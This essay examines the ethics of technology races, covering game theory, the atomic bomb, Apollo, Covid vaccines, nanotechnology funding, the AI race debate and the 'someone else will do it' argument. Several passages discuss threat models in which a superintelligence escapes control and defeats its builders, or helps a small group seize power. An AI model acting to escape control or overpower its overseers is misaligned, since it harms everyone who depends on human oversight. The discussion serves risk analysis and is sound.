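# The ethics of national races to develop emerging technologies: speed, safety and participation

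## What a technology race is, and which technologies have been raced for

A technology race is a competition in which two or more states or firms try to develop a technology first because they believe doing so brings a special reward. The United States and its allies built the atomic bomb believing that Nazi Germany was building one too. The Americans and the Soviets competed to reach the Moon, drug makers and governments hurried to produce Covid-19 vaccines, and American and Chinese companies now compete over artificial intelligence (AI). These races raise ethical questions because competitors have reasons to reduce testing and hide information, and because many of the people who live with the results did not take part.

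The special reward, or prize, is whatever the first to finish gains over those who finish later, such as profit, military advantage or the power to set rules. Without a prize, the parties are only working at the same time. Two cities can both be building sewers without racing, because the city that finishes second gets a sewer that works just as well.

A technology race differs from an arms race because it can end when a competitor reaches its goal. In an arms race, rivals keep enlarging or improving their forces in response to each other, with no point at which they are done. Britain and Germany built battleships this way before 1914, and each new German ship gave Britain a reason to build another.

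In a patent race, firms compete to develop the same invention, and the law gives the winner an exclusive right to it for a limited time, usually twenty years from filing. The legislature creates that prize and can change its size, and an official decides who won. When states race each other, no higher authority can decide who won or adjust the prize.

### Why rivals hurry when both would rather not

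Suppose countries A and B are each developing the same risky technology. Each can test it fully or cut its tests to save time. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each country. They are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A cuts tests | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

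A does better by cutting its tests whether B tests fully (4 against 3) or cuts its own tests (1 against 0). B faces the same numbers, so both cut their tests and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing fully. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested partners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, and both serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

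When both cut their tests, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. If A alone went back to full testing, it would fall from 1 to 0. A could sincerely prefer caution and still be stuck cutting its tests. A common limit that binds both countries at once would help.

The bottom right corner is so bad partly because of shared hazard, a danger that one competitor creates for all of them and for outsiders. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who had no part in the arms race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that an AI race without guardrails "breeds shared danger" where its supporters expect strength. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, which may not matter for predicting what A and B will do but matters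 a great deal for judging them.

A shared hazard can also change the game. If hasty work is dangerous enough to the hasty country itself, cutting tests against a careful rival might bring only 2, not 4. A country that expects care from its rival then does best by being careful (3 against 2), while one that expects haste still does best by hurrying (1 against 0). Mutual care becomes a second Nash equilibrium alongside mutual haste, and which one the countries reach depends on what each believes about the other. Calling a real rivalry a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a factual claim about the payoffs, and it needs evidence.

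### The bomb, the Moon and the vaccines

The race for the atomic bomb had a physical finish line, a weapon that worked. The American project, with British and Canadian help, reached it with a test in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, two months after Germany, the competitor it had feared, surrendered. The Soviet Union, which had its own project and spies inside the American one, tested a bomb in August 1949. By then the technology race was turning into an arms race with no finish line, in which the two countries would build tens of thousands of warheads.

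The United States chose the finish line in the race to the Moon. The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and put the first person in orbit when President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon and bring him home within the decade. His advisers wanted a goal distant enough that the United States could still reach it first. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The Soviet government, whose own Moon rocket kept failing, denied for about twenty years that it had been competing.

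Vaccine developers in 2020 included Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, Moderna, Oxford University with AstraZeneca, and state-backed groups in China and Russia. They were racing for authorization from regulators, which normally follows a large trial. Russia's government set its own standard and registered the Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. British regulators authorized the Pfizer vaccine that December. Coming second was still worth a lot, since the world needed billions of doses and no one company could make them all. The race was also unusual because the firms competed for sales and prestige, but each success helped fight a virus that threatened everyone.

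### Nanotechnology

The nanotechnology race is the least familiar of the five, partly because people have used the word "nanotechnology" for two different things.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for machines that would build products by putting reactive molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler described a factory small enough for a desk. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry molecular parts, and positioning devices would bring the parts together so that they bond at the chosen spot. The factory would join small pieces into larger ones until the product was big enough to hold, and it could also make more factories. By 2003 Drexler was calling this goal molecular manufacturing,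 to distinguish it from everything else that had come to be called nanotechnology.

Nobody has built the molecular factory Drexler proposed, and Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it impossible. Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one. He said that real control takes something like an enzyme, and that the known enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that careful positioning prevents most unwanted reactions if the designer chooses suitable molecules.

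Laboratories mostly make nanomaterials, which are particles, coatings and tubes with features of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a meter. Their small size changes how they behave. Early products included stain-resistant fabric and plastic stiffened with clay. If molecular manufacturing is possible, the race for it ends with the first factory that can build another, but a race for nanomaterials has no finish line.

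Officials did not always distinguish molecular manufacturing from the improvement of everyday products. The National Science and Technology Council, in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), defined the field's essence as working "atom by atom" to create large structures, which sounds like Drexler's idea, but then listed better catalysts and tires. A writer in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers who funded the field were picturing molecular manufacturing, not "stain-free nano-pants." It is hard to know what the lawmakers were picturing, but the more ambitious idea surely did not hurt the field's funding.

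President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress for about $495 million for the next fiscal year, up from $270 million. Foreign competition was part of the case for the program from the start. At a House hearing in 1999, the chairman pointed to research in Europe and Japan and asked whether the American effort was enough, according to the American Institute of Physics. The National Science and Technology Council told Congress that the United States "does not dominate nanotechnology research" and that nearly twice as much work was being done abroad. It concluded that the country needed facilities equal to any in the world, though it also saw opportunities to cooperate with foreign laboratories.

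Other governments then announced programs of their own. Roco (2005), who had chaired the group of agencies that planned the American initiative, dated Japan's to April 2001, South Korea's to November 2001, the European Commission's to March 2002 and China's to 2003. His estimates of government spending, in millions of dollars, come from Roco (2003):

| | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 116 | 270 | 774 |
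| Western Europe | 126 | 200 | 650 |
| Japan | 120 | 245 | 800 |
| Others | 70 | 110 | 800 |
| Total | 432 | 825 | 3,024 |

Between 2000 and 2003 the American budget nearly tripled, but the American share of the total fell from about a third to about a quarter. A weaker dollar somewhat inflates the European figure for 2003. If the aim was to pull ahead in spending, the increase failed, and it may have helped to raise other countries' spending.

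In January 2003, ten senators introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), with a finding that the country was "at risk of falling behind its international competitors" unless it kept up broad funding. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (2003) reported on the bill that September. The committee described fears of self-replicating robots and early evidence that inhaling large amounts of carbon nanotubes is dangerous, but wrote that the United States and its competitors "have begun the race to be the leader in nanotechnology" despite these concerns. It also noted that South Korea and Taiwan had modeled their programs on the American initiative, having earlier in the report counted such foreign imitation as a measure of the initiative's success.

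SpaceRef quoted the House Republican Sherwood Boehlert, a leading supporter, as saying that the United States was the leader in the field and "must remain so," which made being ahead a reason to spend, as being behind had been.

The House had passed its version by 405 votes to 19, and the president signed the final act in December. The act dropped the findings about falling behind, but it made "ensuring United States global leadership" one of the program's activities and ordered regular reviews comparing the country with others (U.S. Congress, 2003). It authorized nearly $3.7 billion over four years. Lawmakers also addressed Drexler's ideas and the possible dangers by ordering one study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method and another of responsible development, including self-replicating machines.

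The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* again described "a race among nations" and again found the United States at risk of losing its lead. By then, cumulative funding for the initiative had passed $45 billion, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*.

This doesn't mean the money was wasted. The planners in 2000 had a good reason to spend it even without a rival, because useful products take ten to fifteen years to emerge and companies seldom wait that long. But no country can ever finish achieving "leadership", because other countries could always spend more the next year.

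### Is AI competition an arms race?

The leading competitors in AI are companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Both countries' governments back them and treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Many politicians call the contest an arms race. When the presidential candidate Andrew Yang did so in a 2019 debate, Pascal and Hwang objected in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve the United States better.

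Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year, but in an arms race two or more rivals raise theirs by over 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25, in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. In 2025 he still put AI at barely 1 percent of the defense budget.

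Scharre considers AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and thinks countries gain from it mainly by using it widely. He sees an ordinary security dilemma between the military powers, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make other states less safe, they respond, and all of them can end up worse off. One of his examples is poison gas in the First World War. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French work on it, and both armies suffered more without gaining much.

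In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) also reject the word "race". They argue that AI has no moment like the planting of a flag on the Moon, which ended the Moon race, and that leads don't last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. They admit that leads in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades. They also admit that AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a long one, though they doubt it.

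Arbel and Tokson's point about the finish line may count against their own argument, because arms races don't have finish lines either. They describe military AI as an "ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities," which is close to what most people mean by an arms race. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) call arms race dynamics "already observable," referring to states that test AI in smaller wars and learn from each other. They set no particular budget threshold. Scharre himself allows that militaries could fall into an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, where predator and prey both get faster and neither gains.

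So the dispute is partly about a definition, and on Wallace's definition Scharre had the stronger case when he wrote. But the definition matters little to the ethics, because a security dilemma or the mere belief in a race is enough to make generals and executives hurry. Scharre worries that talk of an arms race will lead other states to take shortcuts in testing. The American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since based policy on the belief in a race. Arbel and Tokson report that he ordered the military to adopt AI on the grounds that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

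### Speed, safety and participation

All five races raise the question of whether developing a technology sooner, or first, is worth the sacrifices it requires. Scientists who thought in 1942 that Hitler might get the bomb had a clear reason to build it before he did. It is much less clear what the United States would have lost if another country had developed stain-resistant fabric first.

The safety question is how much testing a competitor may skip to save time when some of the people put at risk have no say in the decision and no share in the benefits. Volunteers in a vaccine trial have at least agreed to the risk, whereas the Marshall Islanders did not consent to the American nuclear tests that exposed them to fallout.

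Participation covers both who may build a technology and who gets to use it. Under a 1968 treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons while most others promised never to acquire any. In 2021, rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccine doses. Individuals also face a question of participation. An engineer who thinks a project is dangerous has to decide whether to join it, knowing that someone else will probably take the job if they refuse.

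## What the winner is supposed to gain

Whether a race is worth its sacrifices depends first on the prize. People who argue for racing usually have one of four prizes in mind: military dominance, commercial leadership, the power to set rules and values, and protection from a worse rival. They often don't distinguish between these, although a country that finishes second can still get some of them.

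Of the supposed gains, military dominance depends most on finishing first. Countries hope for a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The usual precedent is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had between 1945 and 1949. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, during the American monopoly. The United States responded with an airlift, as it had few bombs and did not want to start another war so soon.

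Commercial leadership is easier to share. A firm that reaches the market early can collect patents, customers and experienced staff, but latecomers often do well too. American regulators authorized Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine a week after Pfizer's, and Moderna sold nearly $18 billion worth in 2021. Even in science, where credit is supposed to go to whoever is first, the runner-up usually gets some of it. The commercial prize would be much larger if a technology sped up the winning country's whole economy. An economy growing 30 percent a year becomes about fourteen times as large in a decade, while one growing 3 percent becomes about a third larger. The faster-growing country could then afford military dominance as well.

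The leaders may also get to write the rules. The 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons recognized as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. China, the fifth to do so, got the same status as the United States, so a country could benefit from being early without being first. Countries may also hope that winning will spread their political values. Kennedy wanted to reach the Moon partly to impress people abroad who were choosing between the American and Soviet systems. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

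Protection from a worse rival has the most moral force of the four. The scientists who feared a German bomb could want to build one first without wanting to dominate anybody. But a country can get this protection without winning a race. If Germany had given up, or if the bomb had turned out to be impossible, the Allies would have been just as safe from a German bomb.

### The case for racing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), his case for nanotechnology, Drexler expected that somebody would eventually build molecular machines that copy themselves, and that the first country to have them could produce weapons in enormous numbers. A dictatorship with such machines would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers, and might get rid of them. Drexler thought stopping the research would not work. If one country stopped, others would take the lead, and a worldwide ban would require either force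 or inspections that nobody knew how to carry out. So he wanted cautious democracies to stay ahead, do the early work in sealed laboratories, and build defenses before anyone else could build weapons.

Drexler treats the democracies as one side. In a less hopeful scenario from the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later popular book on nanotechnology, the democracies race each other. Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, a hostile Europe tries to overtake it, and the United States joins late with huge resources. All three start military programs, some of them secret.

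Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for AI in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagined superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, working as billions of automated scientists. They could give a military a century of technical progress in less than a decade. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could also rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would not join a rebellion. Aschenbrenner said he favors democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

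Like Drexler, he wanted the lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could delay for six months at the most dangerous point to make sure it could control its AI, but one only two months ahead could not, and would probably rush. He thought a safety treaty would be unstable in a close race because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He expected that the United States would have to enforce safety rules from a position of strength, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

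Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. This financial interest is a reason to read him carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviewed his forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The argument for racing depends heavily on his political forecasts.

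The idea still found support in Washington. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. In July 2025, the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

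Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reduce the case for it to four assumptions: somebody can build AGI soon; a country that controls it while its rivals do not will have a decisive advantage; which country that is matters enormously to a nation's security; and some rival is racing already or will be. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so delay would postpone those benefits. They also say that safety researchers learn most from studying the most capable AI and will soon use it as an assistant, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. If all of this is right, a country that holds back gives up large benefits, gains little safety, and may end up at the mercy of a country that did not.

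This is mostly an argument about national self-interest. A moral argument also needs the premise that this country's victory would be much better for the world than its rival's. Americans tend to find that premise obvious, and it may well be true, but it needs defending to people in the countries that would live under the result.

### Does a lead become a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition had military technology that he estimated was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive against any opponent, and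 that a lead of months might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly.

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had objected to this kind of comparison 27 years earlier. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) pointed out that Iraq had no allies and its technology was a generation old, so beating it was little guide to a war with an equal. He accepted that a country far enough ahead in molecular manufacturing could disarm everyone else, but he did not think any country would get that far ahead. Getting there a few years early would be expensive, while countries that waited could do the same thing more cheaply soon afterwards. They would also have strong reason to hurry once they saw another country pulling ahead.

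Suppose AI goes through thirty levels of ability, and level 30 would easily defeat level 15. It still might not defeat level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the racers tend to imagine that a single level will change everything, when the advantage may come only from being many levels ahead. Whether a country can get that far ahead depends on how easily others can follow.

At present others can follow quite easily. A company can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets the model itself without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which means keeping out the best-equipped states, and put AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner agreed that security was weak. He thought that infiltrating American laboratories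 was trivially easy, and that China would simply take what it needed unless they improved. This is a reason to secure the laboratories, as he recommended, though even the Manhattan Project, with its guarded towns, did not keep Soviet spies out. Until the laboratories are secure, paying to go faster also pays for the rival's progress.

Self-improving AI could still turn a short lead into a long one, as Arbel and Tokson concede. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept this. But each round of self-improvement might bring smaller gains than the last, and nobody knows whether it will.

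A country also has to turn a better design into large numbers of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that any country can quickly turn AI into military dominance. Someone still has to build the drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to solve robotics too, after which factories run by robots would build more robots. That could happen, but building the factories adds years during which rivals can see them going up.

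Molecular manufacturing, if it works, would nearly remove the production bottleneck. Gubrud considered machines that copy themselves every fifteen minutes. A country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, so its rival would have sixteen times as many machines. But both countries might run short of raw materials within a day, and the late starter would then catch up if it had similar resources. The early starter would have a decisive advantage for some hours, and would lose it unless it attacked in that time.

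Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage, because a country that is losing in every other way can still destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome them. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, drones the size of mice would sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories would make thousands of interceptors for every missile that was left. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argued that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would have trouble getting around them. Rendall and colleagues, who report his argument, are less sure. They suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might beat them.

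Fearon seems to be right about any AI that people can currently describe. The attacker has to succeed almost completely. If it destroyed 99 percent of an arsenal of 300 warheads, three would survive, and few governments would accept losing three cities in order to win. Gubrud expected that a nuclear power falling behind would respond by hiding its weapons better and building more of them, and the larger powers could build tens of thousands within about a decade using ordinary technology. This doesn't show that deterrence will hold forever, but it does mean that the winner of an AI race might own the best AI in the world and still have to negotiate with the loser.

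### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI.

A country could miss these gains simply by losing the race. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one whose officials are calling for one. Large AI systems need a great deal of electricity, and Aschenbrenner himself wrote that in ten years China had added roughly as much electrical capacity as the United States has in total. His argument requires China to be strong enough to frighten Americans into racing while still leaving them the long lead that he wanted for safety. He would answer that better security and faster building could provide that lead. Perhaps they could, but then the case for racing depends on the United States doing several difficult things well and in time.

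The prize creates a danger of war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A government that believed a rival was about to get such an advantage would have a strong reason to stop that rival by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing its data centers. The leader's security precautions do not remove this danger, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

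Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country could race without much risk of attack, and they find a problem with each. Its rivals might fail to grasp what the technology meant, but then they would not be racing and there would be nobody to beat. The country might try to hide its progress, but data centers, power lines and chip orders are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would mean they were close behind and the leader had no time to spare for safety.

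Rendall and colleagues concede much of the racers' objection that governments seldom start wars over research. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to picture China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like ordinary computing. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan is another possible source of conflict, because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The argument that a race could lead to war is therefore weakest now and gets stronger as the racers' own predictions come true.

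Writers on nanotechnology had found the same problem earlier. Gubrud did not expect any country to gain a decisive lead, but he expected every country to fear that another might, and thought this fear was the best reason to predict an arms race. In his scenario, tiny armed machines from both sides would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, so close together that whichever side attacked first could destroy much of the other's force before it reacted. He also thought that AI able to do the work of human planners and engineers could cause much the same instability without molecular machines. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the physicist Jürgen Altmann worried about more immediate prospects, including very small robots that could carry weapons or spy. He proposed that governments agree on limits for particular weapons before anyone deployed them, while leaving most of the science unrestricted.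 His argument is easier to accept because it does not depend on anyone building Drexler's factory.

Losing control of superintelligence is the danger without a close precedent. The racers expect it to act on its own, which is much of its military value, whereas an atomic bomb does not pursue goals. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the racers' assumptions make it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would be more likely because AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which would probably be too fast for safety researchers as well.

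Supporters of racing answer that safety research needs advanced AI to work on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They therefore know less at every stage, even if they learn something from each one. Tests that find a system dangerous also do little good if the country cannot stop without falling behind. Several of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or rivals could go to war. Better machine learning will not by itself get China and the United States to sign an agreement.

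Aschenbrenner could accept much of this and still want a lead, because he wanted to use it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues find that plan unclear. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It also assumes that an American government would choose to slow down once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The same problem applies to Drexler's cautious democracies, which may no longer be in the habit of using a lead carefully after years of putting speed first.

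Winning could defeat its own purpose if the aim is to protect democracy, because somebody at home will control a system that can dominate every army in the world. That might be a company, a project director or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far easier. They suggest that the AI would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, but designing and checking such a system takes time and public discussion, and racers will want to move fast and in secret. An American victory might therefore protect the country without protecting its democracy, though this does not make a Chinese victory any more attractive.

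### Would both sides rather stop?

A supporter of racing can accept all these dangers and still argue that holding back alone is worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this argument using a payoff table like that of the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that a supporter would assign a country a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

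That is true only in a narrow sense. With their numbers, racing and holding back do equally well if the rival holds back, but racing does better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their better argument is that racing frightens the rival into racing too. If racing makes the rival certain to race, it brings a payoff of 1, and holding back does better on average as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two in three. They doubt that China is racing to AGI yet, so they think there is still something to lose by starting a race.

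Katzke and Futerman get a stronger result because they think the dangers are greater. They call the situation a trust dilemma, meaning that each country would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A country should then hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89 percent likely to be racing, so inspections could miss quite a lot and still give it enough confidence to hold back. But the 10 and the 2 are invented, and a government that believes in a decisive advantage will not accept that racing alone is worth so little. Both sides can use game theory, but they disagree about how bad a victory could turn out to be.

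### A worked example

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race even if it expects a fair chance of catastrophe. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If American officials consider Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, they will build superintelligence because the risk of losing control is lower.

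A fuller version adds a chance of losing the race. Suppose a country that races has a 60 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster, and that its rival's project would be just as dangerous as its own. The values below are invented, with a rival's victory set at 0 and the country's own at 100.

| Outcome | Value | Chance if the country races | Chance if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country wins | 100 | 54% | 0% |
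| Nobody builds it | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| The rival wins | 0 | 36% | 18% |
| Disaster | -100 | 10% | 2% |

Multiplying each value by its chance and adding the results gives the expected value of each choice. Racing comes to 54 minus 10, or 44, and holding back comes to 40 minus 2, or 38, so the country should race.

The answer is not very reliable, because it depends on probabilities that nobody knows to within a few points. Holding back would be better if the chance of winning without a disaster fell from 60 percent to 53, if the chance of disaster in a race rose from 10 percent to 14, or if the chance that the rival builds the technology alone fell from 20 percent to just under 10.

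But people disagree most about the value of disaster, and that value can outweigh everything else. Holding back becomes the better choice when disaster is valued below -175. At -1,000, racing is worth -46 and holding back is worth 20. A government that thinks disaster is no worse than defeat would value it at 0 and keep racing until the chance of disaster reached one in three.

Serious people have disagreed about whether enemy rule would be worse than human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he said, than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. The slogan makes some sense for a person choosing only for himself, but much less when the choice would also kill everyone in Brazil and India and prevent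 future generations from being born.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1, assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and lets the harm from catastrophe rise above 1, so that it can outweigh anything a country could win. When the harm is low, both countries race, especially if they are nearly level. When it is high enough, both do better by pausing, out of self-interest alone. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind takes the opportunity to race. If the prize is smaller, pausing makes sense at a lower level of harm. It also makes sense in more cases if there is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

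These calculations all use the racing country's own values. A country outside the race might value domination by either winner at 20 and agree with the rest of the table. For that country, the race is worth 8 and restraint about 42. A close ally that expected to share in the victory could get results closer to the racing country's.

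## "If we do not build it, others will"

Calculations like these depend on a guess about what the rival will do if the country holds back, though people who build dangerous technologies often don't treat it as a guess. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

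Altman was making the replacement argument, the claim that building a dangerous technology is permissible because someone else would build it anyway. In full, it goes like this:

1. If we do not build the technology, a rival will.
2. The rival's version would be worse than ours, because the rival is less careful or has worse aims.
3. Our holding back would neither prevent the technology nor delay it by much.
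4. An act is permissible if it leaves the world no worse than it would otherwise have been, and we ought to do it if it leaves the world better.
5. So we may build the technology, and perhaps we must.

People seldom state the moral rule in step 4, but without it the facts about the rival don't settle what anyone may do.

The argument is sometimes plainly good. A kind doctor can reasonably take a job in a brutal prison if the only other candidate is cruel. But the argument also seems to excuse far too much. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) pointed out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. Either the moral rule behind the argument is wrong, or people who use it often have their facts wrong.

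### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known test of the moral rule comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man is not keen on it either, but he says that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that the job would otherwise go to a young chemist without such scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

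J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the book, defended act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its effects on everyone's welfare. On that view, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

Williams objected that this answer comes much too easily. It leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. If he must drop it whenever somebody else is ready to do something worse, other people's plans determine how he lives. Williams called the value at stake integrity, and thought that utilitarians could not make sense of it.

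Williams did not think a utilitarian could avoid the conflict by pointing to less direct harms, such as the misery George might feel in the job or the example he might set for other chemists. If taking the job is right, then George's guilt is irrational and a utilitarian should give it little weight. He is also unlikely to influence other chemists, since hardly anyone is watching him and they have probably made up their minds already.

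Williams gives George a good reason to refuse but no way to stop the weapons. Someone who might die from them could fairly wish that George had taken the job and done it slowly.

### What refusing can change

Glover took the consequentialist view that what matters is how things turn out. He accepted that if refusing a job really changes nothing, taking it is not wrong. But he thought that people who say "someone else will do it" have usually considered only some of the consequences.

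A chemist who turns down weapons work and cares about doing good will probably choose more useful research than his replacement would have done. His refusal may also make weapons research a little less respectable among people who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A chemist who takes the job planning to work slowly has to deceive his employers every day, and he may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

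These effects do not always outweigh the others. Glover admitted that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell would matter more than one by an obscure chemist, and that an obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. George is in roughly that position, so by Glover's method he could still be right to take the job.

The kind of side effect that Glover called a spiral matters a great deal in races. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too, so a few people's decisions can have large effects. Similarly, each country that joins a race may give others a reason to join.

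Glover also distinguished the claim that someone else would do it from the claim that one person's part is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's plate of a hundred beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so on their next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer on a team of a thousand can't treat her thousandth of the danger as zero. But this does not rebut the claim that a replacement would contribute the same thousandth if she refused.

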